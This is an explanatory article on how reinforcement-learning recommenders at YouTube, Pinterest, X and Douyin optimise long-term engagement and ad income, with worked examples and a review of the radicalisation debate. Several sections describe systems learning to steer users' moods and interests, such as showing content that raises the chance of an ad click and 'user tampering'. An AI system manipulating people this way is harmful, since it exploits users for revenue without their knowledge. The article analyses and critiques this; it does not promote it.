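# Reinforcement Learning in Recommender Systems That Also Steer Users Toward Advertisements

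## How a recommender learns from its users, and how advertising pays for it

A recommender system is software that chooses which items (videos, posts, news articles, products) each user sees, and in what order. Recommenders fill the feeds of social networks, the home pages of video sites and the result pages of online shops, where there are far too many items for anyone to look through. Many of these services are free to users because advertisers pay to have their ads placed among the other items.

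Most recommenders learn from records of what users did in the past. Some also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the system makes a choice, receives a numerical reward based on what follows, and is trained to favour choices that lead to a high total reward. In a recommender, the reward depends on what the user does after the system acts, so the system can increase it either by better predicting what the user would do anyway or by changing what the user does. Steering here means the second, whether the influence is good or bad. When advertising income is part of the reward, the rewarded behaviour includes looking at advertisements, clicking on them and buying. Whether a particular system has learned to steer users toward these behaviours, and how much it affects real people, are separate questions.

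### Ranking by predicted response

The usual way to rank a feed involves no planning. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, gives four steps for posts from a user's friends, groups and pages. The system gathers all eligible posts. A lightweight model cuts them to about 500. Further models then predict how the user would respond to each post, and the system ranks the posts by a score computed from these predictions. The models make narrow predictions, such as how likely the user is to scroll past, open a video in full screen, or follow a link out of Facebook, and how long the user would spend there. The inputs include the number of seconds the user spent on status updates in the past 14 days.

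X, the social network that used to be Twitter, has published the step from predictions to score. In the version of May 2026 a neural network takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares, and puts out a probability for each of fifteen actions the user might take on a post. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

The network learns to predict how likely a user is to take each action on a post, and people set the weight for each action. Likes, replies and shares have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights that push the post down.

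In August 2026 the company added the working weights, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, led with the most striking ratio, that copying a link is worth forty likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's analysis of the code, points out that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not a count of what other people have done. It gives weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. If the probabilities were, hypothetically, 0.1 for a like, 0.01 for a reply and 0.0001 for a report, the like and the reply would each add 0.05 to the score and the report would subtract about 0.023. The large weight on reports therefore mostly makes up for their rarity. The Knight First Amendment Institute, discussing an earlier release of Twitter's code, noted that platforms change their weights often and that Twitter had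 already changed its weights file once.

A score of this kind covers one response to one post. A large weight on following an author may well account for the later visits that a follow brings, but if so, a person built that long-term effect into the formula by hand.

### Recommendation as a Markov decision process

RL brings the later consequences into the problem itself. The standard form is the Markov decision process (MDP), a description of repeated choice with five parts. Afsar, Crump and Far (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning based Recommender Systems*, a survey of 97 papers, fill in the parts for a recommender roughly like this:

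- The state, s, is the user's preferences and history with the service, so far as the system has a record of them. One concrete version, from Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, is a table of the user's clicks by category over the last hour, the last six hours and the last day.
- The action, a, is the item that the system shows.
- The reward, r(s, a), is the number that comes back. *EasyRL4Rec* (2024), a software library for building these systems, lists clicks, favourites and dwell time (how long the user stays on an item) as the usual choices. Advertising income can go in the same slot.
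- The transition probability, P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that the user's next state is s′ after the system shows item a in state s.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts against immediate reward.

A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Designers can specify what the system should achieve only through the reward, and Afsar and colleagues describe designing a good one as largely trial and error.

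"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must summarise everything relevant from the past. This assumption is doubtful for people. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their recorded states are identical, even though an article on federal politics is more likely to appeal to Alice than to Bob.

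The transition probability is the part of the MDP that matters most for steering, and X's formula has no counterpart to it. It represents any effect an item has on a person's mood, habits or interests as a change in the odds of the next state. A training process that favours profitable transitions can find them without any concept of persuasion.

The quantity to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of all rewards with each later one shrunk by a further factor of γ:

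G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0, only the first term remains and the system is myopic, optimising just the immediate response to each item. With γ = 1, a click next month counts as much as a click now. Between these values, small differences in γ matter a good deal. A reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its value at γ = 0.9 and about 90% at γ = 0.99. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives a technical reason for discounting, which is that nobody can compute the undiscounted total when a process has no last step. The choice of γ also determines how much of today's satisfaction the system will trade for later rewards.

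No system can try out every possible future for every user. The Bellman equation makes the problem manageable by defining the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states. A state's value is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. If the values on the right side of the equation are correct, looking one step ahead is enough to choose the best action.

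In practice the transition probabilities are unknown. Q-learning, a common algorithm, does without them. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run worth of showing item a in state s, and corrects the estimate after every showing:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of this error each update corrects. Over many showings, the updates carry a late reward back, one step at a time, to the estimate for the item that came before it.

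A recommender can wrongly credit an item for clicks on advertisements. Companies often use off-policy learning, in which they train a new policy on records of what users did under an older one. Suppose the old policy showed a certain video mainly to people who were going to click on advertisements anyway, for reasons missing from the recorded state. The video will then appear to have caused the clicks. Randomly varying what users see guards against this error, but it also means showing some people worse items.

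### Bandits

A contextual bandit is a simpler form of learning by trial that ignores how a choice affects future payoffs. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, developed it at Yahoo for choosing news stories. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", and each article is an arm to pull. At every visit, the algorithm receives features of the user and the available articles (the context), picks an article, and gets a payoff of 1 for a click and 0 for none. An article's expected payoff is therefore its click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of times users saw it.

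The algorithm gets no information about articles it does not show. An article that by chance gets few clicks at first might never be shown again, so the algorithm has to explore. One crude method shows a random article in a small fraction of visits. The Yahoo method, LinUCB, adds to each article's estimated click rate a bonus that is larger where the estimate is less certain, and picks the article with the highest sum. Li and colleagues tested it by replaying more than 33 million recorded events from Yahoo's front page, in which articles had been shown at random, and got 12.5% more clicks than with a bandit that ignored the context.

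That kind of replay assumes that interactions are independent, so showing one article does not affect the next visit. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable across different users, but it is much less reasonable across one user's visits in an evening. Afsar and colleagues use the same assumption to distinguish bandits from full RL, since actions in a bandit problem cannot affect the state. A bandit algorithm's choices may still change its users, but the algorithm cannot credit an item for that change.

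A myopic predictor, a contextual bandit and a long-horizon RL agent might all run on the same feed and use the same records. The predictor ranks items by expected immediate response. The bandit does too, but it also experiments to improve its estimates. The RL agent also considers what is likely to happen after the response, which includes income when the service is funded by advertising.

### What one showing of an advertisement is worth

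Advertisers pay per view, per click or per conversion, which is an action they want the viewer to take, such as a purchase or a sign-up. An automatic auction usually decides whose advertisement appears. Google's *The ad auction* gives the example of a search for "pizza delivery". The system finds advertisements with matching keywords, removes those that are ineligible (because they target another country, say) or rank too low, and puts the rest in order. The rank depends on the bid, the quality of the advertisement and the context of the search, among other factors, and the system also checks whether the expected click-through rate is high enough. According to Google, the bid is the most an advertiser will pay for a click, and the actual price is often lower.

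Meta scores each Instagram advertisement on the advertiser's bid, the estimated action rate (how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants) and a measure of quality, so the highest bidder does not always win.

The company presents this as a way of keeping advertisements relevant, and it may be that. It is also what a seller would do from self-interest, as the arithmetic makes plain. Kocher and Arun, in *Marginal Expected Revenue for Jointly Ranking Auction and Fixed-Price Listings*, a 2026 paper from eBay, give the general form:

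expected income per showing = P(action | showing) × income per action

A platform can compare different kinds of advertising offers by multiplying what each advertiser would pay for an action by the predicted probability of that action. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 a click and 0.3% of viewers would click. Each showing of the ad is then worth $0.006 to the platform. A rival who bids only 50 cents a click but would get clicks from 2% of viewers brings in $0.01 per showing. A third pays a 5% fee on each sale of a $40 product, which 0.4% of viewers would buy, so a showing brings in $0.008. For an advertiser who pays by the view, the probability is 1 and the income is the price of a view. This calculation is approximate because the winner often pays less than the bid and because platforms adjust for quality.

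Under the formula, doubling the chance of a response is worth as much to the platform as doubling the bid. The platform does not set the bids, but the chance of a response depends on who sees the advertisement and on their frame of mind, which the items they saw beforehand can affect.

### Two items, two answers

An example with invented numbers connects learning from users with advertising. A system must show a user item A or item B, followed by an advertisement. The user clicks on A with probability 0.5 and on B with probability 0.3. A leaves the probability of a click on the advertisement at 0.05, while B raises it to 0.15. The operator counts an ordinary click as 1 and an advertising click as 5.

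| | Ordinary click now | Advertising click later | Total, γ = 0 | Total, γ = 0.4 | Total, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 | 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Item B | 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.05 |

A myopic system compares only the immediate rewards, 0.50 for A and 0.30 for B, and shows A. A system with a discount factor γ of 1 shows B, because B's total reward is 1.05 and A's is 0.75. The totals, 0.5 + 0.25γ for A and 0.3 + 0.75γ for B, are equal at γ = 0.4, so the system shows A below that value and B above it.

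A Q-learning agent would reach the same result without being told that B makes users more likely to respond to the advertisement. Its estimate of the value of the state after B settles near 0.75, because about 15 in 100 users go on to produce a reward of 5. From then on, each time the agent shows B, it credits B with the discounted value of that state in addition to the reward from B's own clicks.

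If the advertisement comes several steps later, the discount applies once for each step. At γ = 0.9, item B still has the higher return when the advertisement is eight steps away, but not when it is nine. At γ = 0.99, B has the higher return up to 91 steps away. The reward assigned to the advertising click matters as much as the horizon. With γ = 1 and the advertisement next, B has the higher return only if that click is worth more than two ordinary ones.

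Better prediction would not remove the difference between the two systems. Even if both had the same four probabilities, all of them correct, they would show the user different things, because one maximises the next click and the other maximises a sum.

The choice between A and B depends on how much of the session the reward covers, not on the algorithm's name. A bandit rewarded for a click on the item will choose A, but the same bandit will choose B if its reward is the whole session's income, credited to the first item.

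The example also doesn't show whether B is bad for anyone. The numbers could be the same if B were an honest review of running shoes, followed by a welcome advertisement for shoes, or a video that leaves people unhappy with how they look, followed by an advertisement for cosmetics that does well.

### Why "the algorithm" is rarely one agent

Real feeds come from a chain of several systems, and few resemble the single agent in the example. Meta's account of its Facebook feed covers only posts from a user's own connections. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a separate system of several models for suggested posts, and neither system supplies the advertisements. At X, a separate module inserts advertisements among posts that the ranker has already scored. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* also found a bandit in X's code for giving little-seen posts a chance, but it was off by default.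 Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote in 2023 that major platforms, including Facebook, had begun to incorporate full RL. RL may be just one link in such a chain, alongside a plain predictor and a bandit, with its own reward.

The published formula for X's feed contains no term for advertising income, so that ranker gets no direct credit for choosing an item like B. This is only limited reassurance, because people tune the system's components. eBay's system is deliberately short-sighted. Kocher and Arun value only the next showing of an auction listing, though they note that a fuller treatment could apply Bellman's recursion to all the showings left before the auction closes. Yet eBay put the system into production after A/B tests, which randomly assign users to two versions and compare the results, showed gains in revenue. A company that keeps whichever version earns more over a long enough test can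 end up favouring items like B even when every component is short-sighted.

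## How YouTube chose videos for their effect on later viewing

One component of YouTube's recommender took into account how videos affected later viewing. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018) describe this component, an RL model that the company was running in production, in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*. It was one of many candidate generators, models that each pick a few videos from a catalogue of millions. A separate ranking model then scored these candidates and set the final order of videos on the home page and in the panel of suggestions beside a playing video.

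A video that the user ignored earned no reward. For other videos, the reward reflected what the user did, such as clicking and watching, summed over a horizon of 4 to 10 hours. A video could therefore earn credit for the rest of an evening's viewing but not for bringing the user back the following week.

Chen and colleagues do not list advertising income as part of the reward, but the two were related. According to The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019), YouTube had switched its recommender from maximising views to maximising watch time in 2012, partly because longer viewing would let it show more advertisements. An agent rewarded for viewing time raises advertising income even if it has no information about which users click on advertisements.

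### Learning from another policy's records

REINFORCE, the algorithm that YouTube used, is a policy-gradient method, meaning that it adjusts the policy directly instead of first estimating the worth of each item, as Q-learning does. The policy here is a neural network that gives every video a probability, π(a | s), of being the one to recommend to a user in state s. For each recorded showing, training moves the network's parameters a little way in this direction:

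R × ∇ log π(a | s)

R is the discounted reward that followed after the video was shown. The other factor is the direction in which a small change to the parameters most increases the log probability of that video. A video followed by a lot of viewing becomes more likely in similar states, and other videos become less likely because the probabilities must add up to 1.

The method gives the right answer on average only if the policy in training also chose the videos in the records. At YouTube, the records came from older versions of the model and from other recommenders that worked quite differently. A video that those systems showed constantly has many entries in the records, and each entry further raises the chance that the new policy will recommend it.

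Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten imaginary videos worth 1 to 10 points. The old policy shows the worst video ten times as often as the best. Without a correction, training settles on probabilities proportional to each video's reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. The best video then gets a probability of about 4.5%, the same as the worst, and two mediocre videos get the highest probability, 13.6% each.

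The repair is to multiply each update by an importance weight:

weight = π(a | s) / β(a | s)

β is the probability that the old policy would show the video. If the old policy showed it 1% of the time in a given state and the new one would show it 4% of the time, each record of it counts four times. With these weights, training in the ten-video example learns to show the best video every time. YouTube could not log β for all its recommenders, so the network had a second output that learned to estimate it from the records.

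An exact correction would also need a ratio for every later step, because later rewards depended on what the old policy showed next. The product of many ratios can be enormous or close to zero, which makes training erratic. Chen and colleagues kept only the first ratio and capped it at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%, possibly because a few records that happened to have high rewards had too much influence. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, kept several ratios and got a higher estimated reward per session on a public music-listening dataset.

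The shortcut limits the kind of steering the agent can learn. R still comes from sessions in which older policies chose the later videos. The agent can learn that a video leads to more viewing under the existing recommender, but it can't easily learn a planned sequence that no existing recommender follows. Such sequences could still build up over many releases, because each policy's choices become training data for the next.

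### Filling a page, and what the tests gained

The correction above teaches the model to find the single best video, whereas YouTube shows a page of them. Chen and colleagues treated the page as K random draws from the policy. A video's chance of appearing at least once is then 1 − (1 − π)^K, and training for that chance multiplies each update by a further factor:

K × (1 − π)^(K − 1)

YouTube used K = 16. The factor is close to 16 for a video with a probability near zero, about 3.3 for one with a probability of 0.1, and below 0.1 for one with a probability of 0.3. A video with a probability of 0.2 on each draw already has a 97% chance of being on the page, so raising its probability further would add little, and the small factor leaves room for other good videos. The calculation assumes that the user interacts with at most one video on the page and that a video's value does not depend on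 the other videos shown.

The company tested the changes one after another on live traffic. Training on some deliberately varied recommendations raised viewing time by 0.07%. Correcting for the old policies' choices did not significantly change viewing time, but users watched 0.53% more videos, and the share of nominations from outside the old model's top choices nearly tripled. Chen and colleagues took the extra videos as a sign that users were enjoying themselves more, though the number of videos watched is weak evidence of enjoyment. The top-K correction raised viewing time by 0.85% and slightly reduced the number of videos watched.

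The old and new versions had the same reward function in all of these tests, so the gains show only that the new versions were better at maximizing that reward. None of the tests measured what YouTube gained by rewarding hours of viewing instead of the next click.

### SlateQ and the value of a longer horizon

In *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) made the missing comparison using the ranker for YouTube's home page. The ranker had previously scored videos partly on predicted immediate engagement. They replaced that prediction with an estimate of long-term engagement and kept the network's structure, inputs and other predictions the same.

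The difficulty was that the system shows a slate, a whole list of videos at once, and in principle each possible slate is a separate action. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 videos from 100. SlateQ, their method, avoids the problem with two assumptions. The user picks at most one video before seeing a new slate, and only the picked video affects the reward and the user's next state. The long-term value of a slate A is then a weighted sum over its videos:

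Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) × Q(s, i)

P(i | s, A) is the probability that the user picks video i from the slate, and Q(s, i) is the long-term value of that choice. Picking nothing counts as one of the options. Suppose 30% of users would pick a video that leads to 10 minutes of viewing, and 20% would pick another that leads to 25 minutes. The first adds 3 minutes to the value of the slate and the second adds 5. The expected income from an advertisement is calculated the same way, with the advertiser's payment in place of later viewing.

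The system now had to learn values only for single videos. In a simulation with only 1,140 possible slates, SlateQ earned 6.3% more than random slates did, compared with 2.2% more for an agent that treated each slate as a separate action. Ie and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption is only approximately true, since a thumbnail that the user passes over can still arouse curiosity. They expect watched videos to change the user's state in several ways, including by creating new interests.

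For the live test they used SARSA, a method related to Q-learning. SARSA estimates an item's value assuming the recommender keeps behaving as it does now, whereas Q-learning assumes it makes the best possible choices afterwards. They discounted rewards by elapsed time, because one user might return after an hour and another after a day, and they counted engagement over a period of days. For three weeks, a small share of YouTube's users received the new rankings. Their sessions had consistently more engagement time than those of users who got the production system's rankings, and the difference was statistically significant.

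So a longer horizon, with almost everything else held fixed, got people to watch more. The system may have found videos that suited people better, or videos that changed what they felt like watching next. The test cannot separate these explanations, because both would lengthen sessions.

### Long-term rewards without an RL agent

Pinterest, where users browse and save images called pins, now pursues the same goal with ordinary ranking models. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) explains that full RL needs a lot of interaction data and involves a vast number of possible actions. Its rewards also do not transfer easily between a home feed, a search page and notifications.

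Pinterest wants people to keep coming back, but a return visit happens late and is hard to credit to one pin. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for behaviour within a session that predicts it. They took users who had been active at most one day a week for two weeks, and looked at what they did on a given day before a lasting increase, defined as at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. Only about 4% made the change. Clicking on many pins was associated with a lasting increase at first, but the association became negative once the analysis accounted for how many pins the user had seen. Saving pins remained a good sign, as did following a trail from one pin to related pins, which Pinterest calls a "rabbit hole".

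These are correlations, and people who are about to become keen users may save more anyway. Pinterest still turned the patterns into three "downstream rewards" and tested them on its home feed in experiments lasting about a month. In the results below, a session counts as successful if it includes at least one meaningful action, such as a save or a search.

| Reward | What the model learns to favour or avoid | Successful sessions | Total time spent |
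|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | Favours pins that lead to downloads and screenshots later in the session, with later ones discounted | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Negative reward | Avoids pins that users open and abandon within a second (half a second for less regular users) without doing anything useful afterwards | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| New use cases | Favours pins that users engage with and that are unlike any of their established interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

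The deeper-session reward also increased the number of weekly active users by 0.1%. The negative reward at first used a one-second threshold for everyone. This improved the home feed's overall figures, but less regular users became less engaged and returned less, so Pinterest had to set separate thresholds. Versions of the deeper-session reward then raised the main measures for search, related pins and notifications by 0.14% to 0.25%.

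Pinterest scores pins by a weighted sum of predictions, as X's feed does with posts, but some of Pinterest's predictions concern what happens later in the session. One predicts the discounted rewards that follow a pin, and ranking partly by that prediction is close to what SlateQ did at YouTube. To reward new use cases, Pinterest doubled the weight of the relevant training examples. This reward favours widening the user's interests directly, rather than as a way to increase viewing.

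Matveev and colleagues point out that OneRec and OxygenREC, two deployed recommenders trained with RL, mainly learn to agree with a ranking model and do not optimise long-term reward. Other recommenders still use full RL agents with long horizons. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes one at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that is rewarded for clicks, views, follows and gifts to authors. A company's use of RL is therefore weak evidence that its recommender optimises long-term reward.

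### The charge of radicalisation

Extreme videos might work best for a system that selects videos to increase later viewing. People suspected this before YouTube's use of RL was publicly known. CJR's *Sociologist Zeynep Tufekci says YouTube is an engine for radicalization* (2018) reports that, in Tufekci's experience during the 2016 election, YouTube always recommended videos more extreme than the political material she had searched for.

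In June 2019, The New York Times connected the charge to RL. The newspaper called the new algorithm "a kind of long-term addiction machine" and quoted from a talk given that February by Minmin Chen, first author of the paper on top-K correction. Chen said the algorithm was YouTube's most successful launch in two years and had raised views across the site by nearly 1%. "We can really lead the users toward a different state," she said, rather than recommend what was familiar. A YouTube spokesman confirmed the use of RL but disputed that it was the most successful launch, and said it was meant to counter the system's bias toward popular videos.

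The published tests fit the spokesman's account fairly well, since the correction for old data did move nominations away from the most popular videos. Chen's remark does not concern politics, and the tests also fit it if "state" has its technical meaning, since any RL agent is trained to lead users to states with higher later reward.

For the charge to hold, extreme videos would have to be followed by more viewing than other videos, the system would have to credit them for it and show them to more people, and those people's views would have to change as a result. YouTube's papers document only that the system credited videos for later viewing. With a window of 4 to 10 hours, a video gets credit for starting a long night of similar videos, but not for the months of viewing that follow if it begins a slow political conversion. If the agent did promote extreme videos, it was more likely because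 they led to more viewing that same night. User tampering, which Kasirzadeh and Evans studied in simulation, would have increased this agent's reward only where a change of opinion increased viewing within hours.

The newspaper's main example is also hard to attribute to RL. Caleb Cain, a young man from West Virginia, found his first far-right YouTuber through a recommendation in late 2014, and by the newspaper's account his transformation was complete by November 2016. The launch described in February 2019 as the best "in two years" presumably took place in 2017 or later. The left-wing videos that helped draw Cain away from the far right began to appear in his recommendations in 2018. His story may well be evidence about YouTube's earlier recommenders, which already favoured watch time.

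### Separating the recommender from its users

Most early audits sent automated accounts (bots) through YouTube and recorded what it recommended. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of this research, found that most studies ignored personalisation and many followed recommendations at random from a starting video. Later designs gave each bot a viewing history. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, from 2023, used 360 bots, with 60 for each of six political groups from far left to far right.

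Studies of real people's browsing were less alarming than some audits. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) cites one in which most viewers of extreme videos reached them directly or through links on other sites. It also describes the "amplification paradox", in which audits suggest that recommenders promote extreme content, yet real users seldom watch it unless it matches their existing preferences.

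Bots that follow recommendations can't show where a person would have gone without them, and browsing records don't show what the system offered. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues combined the two methods in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023). They selected 125 viewing histories from a panel of US desktop users, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules: always take the top suggestion beside the video, take a random suggestion from the same list, or take a random one from the home page.

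The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the bot that copied the person. The gap was small for people who mostly watched centrist material and large for heavy far-right viewers. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so 30 of them would widen it by 0.06 to 0.09. Another test with far-left viewers had similar results.

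In a second experiment, bots switched from a far-right viewer's history to a centrist's. Far-right videos had almost disappeared from the side panel 30 to 40 videos after the switch, but a few still appeared on the home page after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that users' own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect. YouTube made a similar claim to The New York Times in 2019 but declined to share the data.

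This is good evidence against the simple version of the charge, that a passive viewer who keeps accepting suggestions drifts to the extremes. But it applies only to YouTube after 2019, when the company changed its recommender and, by its own account, cut watch time from recommendations of "borderline" and harmful content by 50 to 70%. The data also leave out phones, and the bots went through months of viewing in two or three days.

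The comparison also treats the person's real viewing as what they would have chosen by themselves. But that viewing includes clicks on recommendations, and years of earlier recommendations may have shaped the person's tastes. If YouTube had made someone fond of far-right videos in 2017, the method would count that fondness as their own preference in 2022, and the recommender would look moderate by comparison.

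More recent work has not settled the question. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) reports structural asymmetries in YouTube's news recommendations during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Randomised experiments can measure how recommendations affect people, and the title of one 2025 study gives its main finding: *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*.

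Audits are even less informative about RL in particular. They measure the output of the whole system, in which the ranker and the rules against borderline content may counteract an RL candidate generator. A moderate result could mean that the RL component is harmless, or that something else cancels its effect. Bots can show what YouTube offers to an account with a certain history, but because they have no preferences to change, they can't show whether weeks of those offers would alter a person. That possibility distinguishes a long-horizon agent from a good predictor.

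YouTube can turn off long-term optimisation for some users and compare the results, but outside researchers cannot. The SlateQ experiment nearly had the right design for testing the claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalise users. It ranked videos for two groups of real users, counting engagement further into the future for one group than for the other. Ie and colleagues reported how much longer people stayed engaged, but a test of radicalisation would also need to record which videos each group watched and what they wanted to watch afterwards.

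## An agent trained on Douyin data to place advertisements

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Advertising in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that places advertisements among videos. Unlike YouTube's RL agent, which chose videos to increase viewing, it doesn't choose the videos, and its reward includes the income from each advertisement. The team came from Michigan State University and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok and its Chinese counterpart, Douyin. They trained the agent on records from Douyin and named it DEAR, which is also the title of the version published in 2021.

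At many companies, one department builds the recommender and judges it by engagement, while another builds the advertising system and judges it by income. The advertising department then has little reason to care if its ads drive people away. DEAR's reward includes both income and engagement.

### An ad, a position, or neither

Each time a user asks for more videos, the recommender produces a list of six. DEAR then settles three things together: whether to insert an ad in the list, which ad, and where. It can insert at most one, in any of seven positions (before the first video, after the last, or in one of the five gaps). In the terms of a Markov decision process, the action is an ad and a position, or no ad at all. The state has four parts:

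- The videos that the user has recently watched. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, condenses them into 64 numbers.
- The ads that the user has recently seen, which a second network condenses in the same way.
- The context of the request, such as the phone's operating system, the version of the app and the direction of the swipe.
- The six videos in the list, including the platform's predictions of how likely the user is to like, finish or comment on each one.

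The candidate ads also come with predictions, including a click-through rate, so DEAR builds on ordinary predictors. After the user watches the list, its contents join the viewing history, and a recommender that DEAR does not control supplies the next list.

DEAR's network takes in the state and one candidate ad and outputs eight values, one for each position and one for "no ad". With five candidates, five runs cover all 35 pairings of ad and position, and the agent takes the option with the highest value. The usual Q-learning networks are poorly suited to choosing both an ad and a position. One kind takes in only the state and outputs a value for each position, so it cannot compare ads. Another takes in the state and an ad and outputs a single value, so it has to run once for every pairing to compare positions.

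Inside the network, each value is a sum:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

The value function V(s) estimates how good the state is whatever the agent does, and the advantage function A(s, a) estimates how much better or worse a particular option is. Zhao and colleagues justify the split by arguing that whether to insert an ad depends mainly on the state, especially the quality of the list, while the choice of ad and position also depends on the ad. But V adds the same amount to every option, so it can't affect the choice between an ad and no ad. It helps with learning instead. A user absorbed in good videos will produce a high reward almost regardless of what the agent does, and once V accounts for that, A only has to capture the small differences between options.

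### What the reward counts

The reward for each list is:

r = r_ad + α × r_ex

Here r_ad is the income from the ad, or 0 if there is no ad. r_ex represents user experience and depends only on whether the user goes on to another list. Zhao and colleagues chose this measure because they regard users leaving the platform as the main risk of showing too many ads or placing them badly.

The paper defines the score as 1 when the user continues and −1 when the user leaves, but its experiments use 0 for leaving. This halves the immediate penalty for leaving rather than continuing, from 2α to α. In both cases, leaving also ends the session, so the agent loses all later rewards, which it discounts by a factor of 0.95 per list.

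In the experiments' scoring, the weight α is the amount of advertising income that counts the same as getting the user to continue once more. When Zhao and colleagues raised α, users stayed longer and advertising income fell. Lowering it had the opposite effect. They explain that with a higher α, the agent tends to insert fewer ads, or ads that put people off less. They advise platforms to set α according to "their business demands".

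Total reward peaked at α = 1, but this is poor evidence that 1 is the right setting, because total reward is calculated using α. If Zhao and colleagues scored every version of the agent with α = 1, the version trained to maximize that score should have the highest total. If they scored each version with its own α, the totals are not comparable.

### When an ad is worth inserting

Suppose an ad would earn 0.6 and raise the chance that the user leaves after this list from 0.05 to 0.20. Let α be 1, the score for leaving be −1, and W be the value of the rest of the session if the user stays.

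| | Ad income | Score for staying or leaving | Discounted rest of session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ad | 0 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.95 × 0.95 × W | 0.90 + 0.9025W |
| Ad | 0.6 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.95 × 0.80 × W | 1.20 + 0.76W |

Inserting the ad gains 0.30 immediately and loses 0.1425W later, so it is worthwhile only if W is below about 2.1. If leaving scores 0, as in the experiments, the immediate gain is 0.45 and the limit on W rises to about 3.2.

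A user who sees no more ads and has a 5% chance of leaving after each list has a W of about 9.2, so the agent would not show this ad. If the chance of leaving each time is 23%, W is about 2.0 and the agent would show it. More generally, with leaving scored as −1, the agent should insert an ad when:

ad income > d × (2α + 0.95W)

where d is the amount by which the ad raises the chance of leaving.

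Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may be more likely to add an ad when the user is enjoying the list, and will leave ads out when the user is likely to leave. This does not follow from the reward alone. Users who are enjoying themselves probably have a long session ahead, so W is large and the agent loses a lot of reward if they leave. With W at 9, the ad in the example is worth inserting only if it raises the chance of leaving by less than about 6 percentage points, whereas for a bored user with W at 1 the limit is about 20 points.

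The agent will therefore treat the two users the way Zhao and colleagues expect only if ads hardly bother contented people but drive many bored people away. That may well be true, but the agent would have to learn it from the data. If an ad raised the chance of leaving equally for both users, the agent would show more ads to the one who was about to leave.

### A higher score with simulated users

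The data came from a million Douyin sessions by 188,409 users in March 2019. The average session lasted 18 minutes and included 55 videos, and 55% of the recommendation lists contained an ad. Advertising income averaged 0.667 per session (the paper gives no unit). The first 70% of the sessions were used for training and validation, and the rest for testing. DEAR learned off-policy from sessions generated by Douyin's existing policy, which used a predictor called Wide & Deep.

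Zhao and colleagues compared DEAR with the other systems in a simulation, without live users. A program generated the income and decided whether the simulated user stayed or left.

| System | Average reward per session |
|---|---|
| Policy in use (Wide & Deep) | 9.12 |
| DEAR with a random ad in place of the chosen one | 9.74 |
| Recurrent network that predicts immediate responses | 9.87 |
| DEAR's network with supervised training instead of RL | 9.94 |
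| DEAR with the chosen ad in a random position | 9.96 |
| Two-level RL, with separate networks for position and ad | 10.27 |
| DEAR without the value/advantage split | 10.57 |
| DEAR | 10.96 |

DEAR scored 20% higher than the policy in use, a gain of 1.8 points. The supervised version had the same network, so the network and its inputs account for about 0.8 points of the gain, and RL training for the other 1.0. DEAR's score fell by more than a point when the ad was chosen at random.

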